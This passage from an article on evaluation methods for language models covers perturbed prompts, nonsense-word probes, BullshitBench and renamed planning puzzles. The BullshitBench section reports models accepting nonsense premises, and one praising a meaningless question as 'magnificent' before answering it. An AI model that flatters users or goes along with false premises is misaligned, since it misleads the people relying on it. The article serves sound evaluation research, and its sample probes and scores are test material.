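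Without a human check, rewritten prompts that have lost their original meaning can stay in the test set. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) reports a check of prompts that a program had rewritten to resemble the English of non-native speakers. Depending on the setting, only 60% to 73% of the rewrites kept both the meaning and the key information. A model may do worse on such a set partly because some prompts no longer contain the information it needs.

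Finally, the tester records the expected answer before running any model. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process because writers who see a model's outputs drift towards that model's quirks. For antonym and disfluent items, the record should also state which reply would suggest that the model used the shortcut. As a precaution, someone who has not seen the original question can answer the new one. If that person writes "France", the new wording has failed to break the original meaning.

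### Opposites that leave the meaning intact

Some of the antonym items that Shaib and colleagues published would probably fail that precaution. In their controlled experiment, the model had to complete sentences that they kept vague because a phrase like "is located in" would reveal the subject by itself. The exact version for countries was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which the model should complete with "France". The antonym version was "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". "France" is still a sensible completion because "lack" reverses "have" and "detachment" reverses "association", so the two changes cancel.

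Another antonym item begins "Common ignorance suggests that" and then says one thing "rarely connects to" another. A reader may well infer that informed people believe the opposite, which again supports the original answer.

Researchers already knew that double reversals can preserve meaning. In one CheckList test, a model should treat "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?" as the same question. BERT failed this test 81.6% of the time. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording test questions, includes double negatives among its rewordings that preserve meaning. Tests differ on whether this construction breaks a question or rewords it faithfully.

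If 40 of 100 antonym items contain reversals that cancel, a model that reads perfectly will give the original answer to those 40 and appear to follow the template 40% of the time. The largest model in the experiment, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, scored about the same on the antonym and synonym versions, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as syntax overriding meaning. But a model that understood every word would also score the same on both versions of items like the one about detachment.

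Reversing the meaning only once avoids the problem. The prompt "Paris is generally understood to lack a fundamental association with" keeps all the tags, and "France" is now clearly a wrong answer.

The questions about tweet sentiment have a different flaw. One antonym version asks "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" and offers the labels positive, negative and neutral. For a positive tweet, negative and neutral are now both right, but the expected answer is still "positive". Keeping the original label makes some sense, because the aim is to test whether the model answers as if nothing had changed. But the score no longer measures accuracy. A perfect reader scores 0%, a model that guesses scores 33%, and a model that ignores "not" scores the same as it does on ordinary questions.

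The number can also miss the error it is meant to detect. In one published example, the tweet is about using less cream in risotto and the recorded label is "positive". GPT-4o-mini ignored the "not" and answered that the attitude was neutral. Because this answer differed from the label, the item counts as one where the model did not rely on the old pattern.

Inserting "not" may also change the template, because it adds an adverb to the tags unless the original had one in the same place. A better item would offer only two labels and mark the opposite label as correct.

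The simplest safeguard when paraphrasing questions is to avoid negation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) had a model write five paraphrases for each of 53,966 questions and instructed it to avoid negations.

### Questions written by a program or a language model

Writing that many paraphrases by hand would be impractical. The experts who built the contrast sets usually needed one to three minutes for each edited example, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Shaib and colleagues wrote two sentences by hand, had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet produce the rest, and then checked and corrected its output. The sentence about a "superficial detachment" is in the published set despite this check.

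Generated questions also introduce new correlations. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave language models the same instructions that crowd workers had received for SNLI, a dataset of premises and hypotheses. Classifiers they trained on the hypotheses alone reached 72% accuracy on the human-written hypotheses and between 86% and 96% on those from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs, mostly to contradict a premise about some other activity.

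Checking the labels would not have revealed this. In a sample, the researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, a slightly higher rate than for the human-written pairs. Each item can be correct while the set as a whole is predictable. If a language model writes 500 antonym items and uses "lack" in most of them, a model under test could pass by declining to answer whenever it sees "lack".

The choice of which model writes the questions also matters. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three leading models each wrote texts, translated them and graded all three models' translations. Each model ranked itself first on average. This advantage shrank for all three models but did not disappear when the translations were scored with an independent measure, so both the writing and the grading contributed to it. The experiments mainly used languages with little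 training text, such as Bemba and Aymara, so the effect on English questions is probably weaker. Still, it is easy to have a different company's model write the questions.

A program that assembles questions from fixed parts avoids the patterns a language model would introduce, but it introduces others. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLADDER, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. CLADDER can produce new questions at any time, so a model cannot have memorised them all. The researchers generated 9,866 questions and looked for patterns in them.

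In one type of question, the answer is always "no" when the question asks whether one thing affects another and "yes" when it asks whether it does not, whatever the numbers are. Another type can include up to seven probabilities and a description of what causes what, but comparing the first two probabilities and noting whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time.

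Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on features such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and whether it contained certain phrases. It answered 87% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model from OpenAI, scored 84% without step-by-step reasoning and 94% with it.

They also removed information that the questions cannot be solved without:

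| Change to the questions | Result for the language models tested |
|---|---|
| Remove the background conditions, the description of causes, or both | Accuracy falls by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points |
| Remove the first probability, the second, or all of them | Accuracy is still 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing |
| Switch to CounterBench, a similar test from other researchers | Commercial models score 49% to 52% |

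Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. The high scores without essential information are good evidence of some shortcut, but other results fit this explanation less well. On the questions whose answer depends only on "affect" or "not affect", the random forest scored 100%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73% without reasoning and 70% with it, so it had not learned the easiest pattern. The random forest also scored 79% on CounterBench, far above the commercial models, which suggests that it uses different cues from theirs. A firmer conclusion is that a high score on CLADDER can't distinguish causal reasoning from pattern matching.

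Varying the wording only partly helps. *CausalFlip* (2026), another set of generated causal questions, pairs similar questions that have opposite answers, so that matching by topic should fail. The paper reports that models could still exploit phrasing, and adds a second format in which the model judges a statement instead of answering a question. Using two formats makes phrasing harder to exploit, but a model can still learn both formats.

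Clarke and colleagues suggest either keeping the generator and its output secret or always reporting the score of a simple model trained on the public questions. The second suggestion also suits a set of reworded questions. The tester trains a small classifier to predict, from the replacement words alone, which items have an answer. If the classifier does much better than guessing, the replacement words reveal which items have an answer, and the tester has to rewrite the items before using them.

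## Nonsense questions that have no answer

A nonsense-word probe can keep a question's grammar but destroy its meaning, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The right response is then to say that there is nothing to answer. A planning problem with invented names, by contrast, still has a right answer because its logic is intact. If a model answers "France" to the Paris question, that doesn't prove it relied on the grammatical pattern, because it may have guessed what the user meant or responded to the word "Paris" alone. Whether the tester can rule out these explanations depends on which words they replace, how much text they leave and whether they allow the model to decline.

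### Choosing the replacement words

The simplest replacements are random real words. For instance, Shaib and colleagues turned "Common knowledge suggests that X typically pairs with Y" into "Common Jell-O orbits that X vertically collapses beyond Y". But real words keep their meanings, so "orbits" and "collapses" could lead a model to talk about stars.

A program can make such sentences in bulk by shuffling words. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that shuffles the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a batch of web text, swapping only words with the same detailed part-of-speech tag. A plural noun, for example, can only replace another plural noun. This preserves the grammar, as does leaving function words such as "the" and "of" in place. The drawback for a tester is that nonsense made from a batch of geography questions is still full of geography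 words, which reveal the domain.

Invented words avoid this. Researchers call the result Jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem of 1871. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) used Jabberwocky sentences to separate syntax from meaning when studying what language models represent internally. Its invented words came from the ARC Nonword Database, which lists 358,534 one-syllable strings that look like English, and from a subset that another researcher had checked by hand for plausibility. A tagging program can mislabel unfamiliar words, so it is safer to copy the grammatical labels from the original sentence, as this study did.

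A third option is to replace every content word with "BLANK". This removes any association an invented word might have, but it makes the question look like a fill-in exercise, which may lead the model to fill something in.

In a short question, which words the tester replaces matters more than what replaces them. The usual Jabberwocky method replaces content words and keeps function words. It might turn "Where is Paris located?" into "Where is Paris glarned?", which can still reasonably be answered with "France". Replacing the name instead gives "Where is Scrill located?", a meaningful question about a place that doesn't exist. To destroy the meaning, the tester has to replace "where" and "is" as well as "located", as Shaib and colleagues did in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

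### Associations of invented words

Invented words can still carry some associations. Waal and Cassani (2025), in *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, studied 1,500 invented words that people had rated from negative to positive. They fitted a formula that predicts how positive a real word is from a language model's internal representation of it, then applied it to the invented words. For five models, the correlation between the predictions and people's ratings was between 0.33 and 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that only counted the letters in each word also reached 0.41, so the models' representations may capture little more than spelling.

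One cause is resemblance to a real word. People who rate "toutured" are probably thinking of "tortured". But when Waal and Cassani kept only the 309 invented words that were at least two letter changes away from any real word, the models' correlations were still between 0.30 and 0.39.

Researchers put invented words at the end of 100 ordinary sentences. In three of the five models tested, the tone of the sentence largely determined how positive the invented word appeared. In RoBERTa, the word's own association also still mattered. A question made entirely of nonsense has no such context, so the associations of its words may have more influence.

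Some evidence points the other way. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word, and compared the choices with those of 60 Italian speakers. The models matched individual speakers 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, and only one result, from a model trained mainly on Italian, was reliably better than chance. FastText, an older program that represents a word by its overlapping groups of letters, matched them 66.3% of the time. The speakers disagreed so much that always choosing the majority's answer would have matched only about 70% of their choices, so FastText's result is close to the maximum.

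Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be tokenisation, the splitting of text into the chunks that a language model processes. GPT-4o splits the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and "-etta" is an Italian ending that means "small". It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which would give an Italian reader a clue to its meaning. They also suggest that models trained mostly on English may not have learned the associations of Italian spelling. If so, English probes would be more exposed to the problem.

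Waal and Cassani examined the internal representations of fairly small models, while Chen and colleagues examined the answers of mostly larger ones, using only 50 items per experiment. Together, the two studies suggest that the associations exist but only weakly affect a model's answers. A tester can guard against them by choosing strings that are far from any real word, and by writing each probe several times with different strings to check whether the answer changes.

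### Why an answer does not prove a shortcut

Even when a question's words are meaningless, the answer doesn't reveal how the model produced it. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, point out that a plausible output can come from surface patterns or from a grasp of what the prompt means. They call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. To address it, they described invented languages to models, without examples, and asked for text that followed the rules. Familiar word patterns often pointed away from the correct output, so a model that relied on them alone should have failed. For every rule, at least one model showed clear signs of following it.

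The answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" does little to show whether a model is using the template as a shortcut. A model that follows the template will probably say "France", but so will a model that assumes the user garbled a question about where Paris is. Suppose the first would say "France" 90% of the time and the second 80%. The answer "France" would then favour the shortcut explanation by only 9 to 8.

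The second explanation would be far-fetched if models could not make sense of nonsense. Some of them can, to a surprising degree.

### Translating Jabberwocky

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words in ordinary English passages with nonsense and asked models to translate the result back. A program swapped the stem of each content word for a random string from the ARC database and kept the ending. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". Function words, numbers, punctuation and capital letters stayed the same, and a repeated word received the same substitute throughout a passage. Half of the substitutes had no real English word one letter away, and the rest had one or two.

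The main test used 150 passages, 50 each from podcast transcripts, screenplays and fiction. They averaged 557 tokens, or roughly 400 words. GPT-5.1, using a medium amount of step-by-step reasoning, translated each one. Lupyan and Yang then scored each translation's similarity to the original with another OpenAI model, which turns texts into lists of numbers. Because any two pieces of fiction have something in common, they also compared each translation with a randomly chosen original of the same genre. The average similarity was 0.59 to the right original and 0.43 to the random one.

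Individual scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.99, and many of the translations were only partly right. In an earlier trial, one of Google's Gemini models also produced a partly right translation, of a passage about how US federal rules on hearing-aid labels override state ones. Gemini kept the relationship between federal and state law but changed the hearing-aid labels to cigarette labels.

Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that their measure is unreliable between about 0.3 and 0.75, where a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and right details. The average of 0.59 is in that range. In one case, a sentence about an old mare grazing in a sunny pasture was translated as one about a young person playing near a path, with a similarity of 0.64. The gap between 0.59 and 0.43 is good evidence that the translations preserve some meaning, but not that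 a typical translation is accurate.

To find out which clues mattered, they made the passages harder in several ways:

| Version of the passages | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Every content word replaced with "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Standard nonsense words | 0.589 |
| Punctuation reduced to full stops | 0.560 |
| Auxiliary verbs also replaced with nonsense | 0.558 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | 0.499 |
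| Capital letters and numbers removed | 0.476 |

The first two results are nearly the same, so the model needed neither the invented words nor any sign that a word was repeated. However, it needed the small words and marks that the standard version leaves in place. Passages with proportionally more function words were also easier to translate. Grammar and function words can therefore carry enough meaning to justify an answer, so a tester who leaves them in has not destroyed the meaning.

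#### Memory and reasoning

The model might have recognised the passages from its training. The one near-perfect translation was of the opening of *Great Expectations*, and it included the name Pirrip, which the model could not have inferred from grammar. To test this, Lupyan and Yang made nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source known to be in the training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The published passages averaged 0.69 and the unpublished ones 0.61. The difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real advantage.

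A model can recognise a famous subject even in an unpublished text. The best translation from the essays, with a similarity of 0.92, describes a man called Chow moving into an apartment building with his wife. The essay was about Chow Mo-wan, the main character in the film *In the Mood for Love*. The nonsense version had replaced his name, so the model probably recognised the plot. It had not memorised the essay, and it did not work out "Chow" from the sentence structure.

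Only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, succeeded at the task. Lupyan and Yang report that base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, could not do it, and that instruction-trained models without reasoning did it badly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1. Lupyan and Yang left the full comparison for another publication, so there are no scores to show how large the differences were. The same reply to a nonsense probe may need a different explanation if it comes from a reasoning model, because such a model has more opportunity to reconstruct the question.

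A model can use patterns to reconstruct meaning. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a companion study, describes a model translating "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", and argues that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence. A tester needs to know whether a model uses the pattern as one clue among several or follows it even when the words contradict it. A sentence with no meaningful words cannot reveal the second behavior, because it has no words that could contradict the pattern.

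### Three words and a name

A long passage contains many clues that constrain one another. In the passage on American law, the invented word "phlaint" stands for "law" and occurs nine times. One sentence begins "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint, the strith phlaint is whoaped". Few things come in two kinds, one of which cancels the other when they conflict. Each further sentence narrows the possibilities. When Lupyan and Yang gave a model some of the passages one sentence at a time, its translations improved as the text grew longer.

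Longer passages help people too. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults read a 600-word children's story full of invented words, and 38% then correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". No one in the group that hadn't read the story chose it. A tester therefore can't assume that a long nonsense passage is meaningless to a careful reader.

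"Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has no function words, repetition or surrounding text to serve as clues. The Jabberwocky results came from texts of several hundred words, so they don't show that a model could work out the original question from its structure.

The name "Paris" is still there, however. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) concludes that models handle garbled text by filtering out the noise and inferring a meaning from the words that remain. Here, "Paris" is the only word that points to a sensible question. If a model has learned that users usually want a short fact, "France" is an obvious answer, whatever the order of the other words.

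Two other prompts can help show whether the name is enough. The first is "Paris?" by itself. If the model answers "France" as often as it does to the full probe, the tester has no evidence that the template contributes anything. The second keeps the template and replaces the name, as in "Quickly sit Scrill clouded?". A model that names a country here cannot be using what it learned about Paris, and since the other words don't suggest a country, the template becomes a much more likely explanation.

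### BullshitBench

Users are more likely to ask a fluent question that rests on a confused idea than to type a string of random words. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, consists of such fluent questions, including one about the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a company board's resolution. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, but it has no intensity that could be measured by the paragraph.

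The second version has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judge each answer, and the final score is the average of their marks:

- Clear pushback (2 points) means that the answer rejects the premise.
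- Partial challenge (1 point) means that it raises a problem but still works with the premise.
- Accepted nonsense (0 points) means that it treats the question as valid.

Arena, an organisation that ranks AI models, reports results from spring 2026 for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of nonsense questions clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and Anthropic's models took the top 11 places. The best models from OpenAI and Google at the time both reached 48%, while GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large were at 2%. By May, the project's repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, listed 156 combinations. The newest was GPT-5.5 chat, which clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

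BullshitBench tests something different from a nonsense-word probe. Its questions are grammatical and use real terms, so a model needs to know the subject to spot the fault. A model may also spot the fault but go along with the user anyway. The benchmark doesn't compare each question with a sensible one that has the same sentence pattern, so a low score isn't evidence that a model relies on a syntactic template.

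#### Detection or refusal

Ashita Orbis's critique, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, analyses 8,000 of the published answers and argues that the scores reward a style of refusal as well as the ability to detect nonsense. The judges are instructed to give no points to an answer that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then responds to it. When asked about fiduciary intensity, Gemini 2.0 Flash said that this was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave it 0, the same score as an answer that didn't flag the nonsense at all.

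A text search found explicit signs of detection, such as "not a real concept", in 194 of the 3,242 answers marked as accepted nonsense, or about 6%. Nobody checked these matches by hand, so the figure is approximate. Rescoring all of them as partial challenges would raise the averages only slightly, from 1.352 to 1.364 on the two-point scale for Anthropic, from 0.769 to 0.782 for OpenAI and from 0.428 to 0.483 for DeepSeek. The benchmark mixes two abilities, but these cases don't explain Anthropic's lead.

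Of 25 models tested with different amounts of reasoning, 8 scored higher with more reasoning, 11 scored lower and 6 showed no significant difference. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so it uses the extra thinking to construct an answer. Ashita Orbis's critique attributes the lower scores partly to length, because the judges check whether the answer outweighs the pushback. More reasoning shortened Claude models' answers by an average of 47 characters and lengthened other models' answers by an average of 155. Scores tended to fall most for the models whose answers grew most.

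The causation could also run the other way, since a model that accepts a premise has more to write about. The critique's main example is open to the same doubt. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected one of the legal questions and scored 2. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", answered it at length and scored 0. Praising a meaningless question is weak evidence that the model detected the problem, though Ashita Orbis sees a deeper understanding in the second answer.

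The benchmark's description partly answers the criticism. According to the repository, the test measures whether models detect nonsense, call it out clearly and avoid continuing with it, so an answer that only detects the nonsense fails by that standard. Even according to the critique, this standard is defensible. A patient who asks about a made-up medical concept and receives a treatment plan is badly served, even if the model noticed that the concept was made up. The label "Detection Rate" on the project's charts is harder to defend, because it names only one of the three things the score combines.

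The judges also add uncertainty. They disagreed on 30% of answers, and the Gemini judge used the middle mark only 5% of the time. The GPT judge rated OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did.

### Instructions, controls and scoring

These studies suggest several rules for designing nonsense probes. First, the tester should say whether the model may decline. Lupyan and Yang told their models to be specific instead of giving up, so the translations don't show what the models would do without that instruction, only what they can do when asked. If a test demands a one-word answer or offers only a list of countries, a model that recognises the nonsense cannot indicate this, and the tester learns very little from an answer of "France".

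It is better to run every probe twice, once as written and once with an added instruction such as "If the question has no clear meaning, say so." A model that answers "France" only without the instruction was probably accommodating the user. If it still gives that answer with the instruction, it either failed to detect the problem or failed to follow the instruction.

Second, the test needs answerable controls. BullshitBench has none, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. Suppose two models each decline 90 of 100 nonsense probes. If the first also declines 5 of 100 answerable questions and the second declines 80, only the first reliably tells nonsense from answerable questions. The controls should look as strange as the probes, or a model could pass by rejecting anything with an unfamiliar word. One way to do this is to include an invented word and define it,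 as in "A scrill is a capital city. Which country has Paris as its scrill?"

Third, the tester should score guessing, repairing and declining separately. For "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", the replies might look like this:

| Reply | Category | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "France." | Guess, expected answer | Use of the template, a response to the name, or an unstated repair |
| "Paris is often cloudy in winter." | Guess, other answer | A response to the surviving words, not the template |
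| "I'm not sure what you mean, but if you're asking where Paris is, it's in France." | Repair | The model noticed the fault and inferred a question |
| "That doesn't make sense to me. Could you rephrase it?" | Decline | The model noticed the fault |

A scoring program that searches only for "France" would group the first and third replies, although the third is arguably the most helpful of the four. Whether a repair counts as a pass depends on the product. A travel assistant should probably attempt a repair, while a system that fills in medical records should ask the user to clarify.

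The tester also has to keep replies that don't fit the requested format. Chen and colleagues excluded trials in which a model gave no answer or chose both options, which removed up to 30% of one model's data. That was reasonable in a study of word associations, where every trial called for a choice, but in a test of questions that have no answer, the same rule could delete the correct responses.

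## Nonsense names in problems whose logic is intact

A tester can replace only the names in a logic problem with meaningless ones and keep every rule. The problem still has a correct answer, which a program can check. With a question that has no answer, the tester would have to judge whether a guess, a repair or a refusal was reasonable. A model that solves the problem with familiar names but fails with meaningless ones may have been relying on what the words usually mean instead of on the rules in the prompt.

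### A block puzzle in two vocabularies

Most probes of this kind use planning problems, in which the solver must find a series of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. The classic one is Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table. For example, block B might start on block A, and the goal might be to have A on B.

The renamed version here uses a vocabulary from *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026). "On" becomes "craves", "on the table" becomes "planet", "clear" (with nothing on top) becomes "province", "holding" becomes "pain" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". The starting facts are "B craves A", "planet A", "province B" and "harmony", and the goal is "A craves B".

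| Step | Plain action | Renamed action | Facts it requires | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack B from A | Feast B from A | B craves A, province B, harmony | pain B, province A, planet A |
| 2 | Put down B | Succumb B | pain B | province A, planet A, province B, planet B, harmony |
| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A | province A, planet A, harmony | pain A, province B, planet B |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | pain A, province B | A craves B, province A, planet B, harmony |

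Anyone who has played with blocks can solve the plain version without reading the rules, but solving the renamed version means relying on the rules alone. For instance, a solver cannot begin by attacking A, because "attack" requires "province A", which is not among the starting facts.

Puzzles like this are known as Mystery Blocksworld and come from PlanBench, a 2023 set of planning tests. Kharlapenko and colleagues write that ordinary instruction-trained models scored almost nothing on it, while the first reasoning models scored 20% to 30%. In their own runs on 300 four-block puzzles, GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% with plain names to 18% with the vocabulary above, and that of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fell from 96% to 35%.

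However, the two prompts differ in more than the names. The plain prompt gives the rules in ordinary sentences, while the renamed one lists the facts that each action requires and changes. The renamed prompt also keeps the word "blocks" for the objects, which is a clue. A stricter test would use the same format for both versions and rename the objects too.

### The test on 360 new planning tasks

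Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a stricter and much harder test. They took eight types of problem from a 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks of each type. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones had up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

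Each model received the rules and the task in a formal planning language, with two solved examples from other types of problem and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools. For the renamed version, the researchers replaced the name of every action, object and relation with a random string. A validation program then checked each plan.

The researchers compared the models with three classical planners, which are programs that search for a plan by applying the rules mechanically. These planners treat names only as labels, so renaming cannot affect their scores. The best of the three, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 of the 360 tasks. The renamed tasks are exactly as solvable as the originals, so a systematic fall in a model's score must come from how the model handles the names.

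| Model | Solved with familiar names | Solved with random strings | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

All six models did worse when random strings replaced the names, so familiar names evidently help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many renamed tasks as the best classical planner, which it could not have done by relying on the usual meanings of words. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks, but this is less informative because it had solved only 20 with the original names.

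Some scores also rose with random strings, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with familiar names and 39 with random strings. On Spanner, another of the eight types, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 31 to 41. Unless the strings made those tasks easier, scores vary by several tasks by chance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 may be partly due to that variation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in this comparison, and later work has mostly tested older ones. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, November 2026) reported results for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, using random English words as the new names. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89% to 56% and o4-mini from 92% to 44%. On a much simpler task, in which a character walks across a grid to an object, they lost only 3 and 6 points, respectively.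 The size of the loss therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and these results don't show whether the newest models still have the weakness.

### When the model recognises the puzzle

Replacing the names does not hide a problem's structure. A model trained on many Blocksworld problems may infer that "feast" means "unstack", translate the puzzle back into familiar words and solve it. Its score would then not drop, even if the model could solve the puzzle only in those words.

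Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning for signs that the model recognized the disguised problems. The model consistently identified the original problem in four of the eight problem types and never did in the other four.

| Type of problem | Recognised | Solved with familiar names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | −3 |
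| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 | −4 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 | −1 |

If Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores had depended on recognising the problems, it should have lost a larger share of tasks where it did not recognise them. It lost 7 of 141 tasks in the problems it did not recognise and 7 of 104 in those it did. This is fairly good evidence that the model can plan with meaningless names. However, the comparison covers only four types of problem on each side, and a model may recognise a problem without mentioning it.

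Recognition did matter for QwQ-32B. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 65% across the 20 vocabularies that Kharlapenko and colleagues tested. It scored highest with random strings such as "tltezi", although these seem to disguise the problem most thoroughly. QwQ-32B recognised that version as Blocksworld, probably because its training data had included something similar, and solved it in about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Accuracy was 29% with invented words such as "flixate" and 5% with gardening verbs ("plant", "harvest", "nurture", "prune").

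QwQ-32B kept two-thirds of its accuracy with the random strings but only a twentieth with the gardening verbs, so a tester's conclusion would have depended on which of the two they used. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that related words are the hardest for a model to ignore. Their cooking vocabulary is an exception, since the model scored 27% with it, about the same as with the invented words. The safest course is to use several vocabularies and report the score for each.

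Changing the form of the problem as well as the names hides the original problem more thoroughly. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) turned Blocksworld into an abstract puzzle about rewriting a graph, a network of points and links. Gemini 3 Pro still found many of the shortest possible plans but began to fail on smaller problems than it did with blocks. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that the unusual format may have caused some of the failures.

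### When the names are hard to handle

A model that takes no shortcut could also do worse after renaming, just as a person who is good at algebra will make more slips if *x* and *y* become "xq7Rt" and "xq7tR". Gemini 3.1 Pro needed many more reasoning tokens for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. A failure caused by running out of tokens is not evidence of a shortcut. *EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a system that has a language model propose and repair plans, also reports that misleading names lengthened the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B. The system needed a larger reasoning allowance to beat an earlier system's score of 70%.

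The clearest evidence that some names are hard to handle in themselves comes from a game in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to open every locked door in a vault. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, ran 40 identical games with each of three kinds of meaningless name. The model won 26 with single letters, 24 with pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand" and none with random strings such as "5GOSZE6r". Familiar words were missing from all three versions, so their absence can't explain the difference. With the random strings, the model lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that did not exist. With the pronounceable words, it invented a fantasy story that included a "rune-sphere", which was not in the game. No version used ordinary names, so the experiment does not show how much they would have helped.

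Random strings are not always the hardest names. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked for the exact position after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was:

| Names in the rules | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Original names | 73% |
| Random strings | 64% |
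| Numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2") | 58% |
| Unrelated dictionary words | 52% |

The researchers suggest that dictionary words have meanings that conflict with the rules, and that placeholders are easy to mix up. The gap between placeholders and the original names grew from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten, which is consistent with the model gradually mixing up the names.

For computer programs, misleading names lowered accuracy less than obscure ones. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports that median accuracy on human-written programs fell by 19 points when the language's keywords were swapped and by 32 points when they were obfuscated.

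A tester can partly separate these causes by replacing the names in the same problems with single letters, then random strings, then misleading words. Single letters are meaningless but easy to copy, so a drop in accuracy with letters suggests that the model was relying on familiar words. A further drop with random strings suggests that it has trouble handling the names themselves. If misleading words reduce accuracy more than letters do, their ordinary meanings are probably interfering with the model's use of the rules. The separation is imperfect because even with single letters, the model must keep track of what each one means, such as "k" for "pick up".

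Świechowski and colleagues also came across a more direct test, which keeps the familiar names and changes a rule. In one of their games, about farmers, an oversight in the rules means that a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind already held. The Gemini models predicted positions as if the player kept everything, which fits common sense but breaks the rules. They may have been correcting an obvious mistake, since Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked. A tester who uses this method should therefore state that the strange rule is intentional.

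### What models do with renamed symbols

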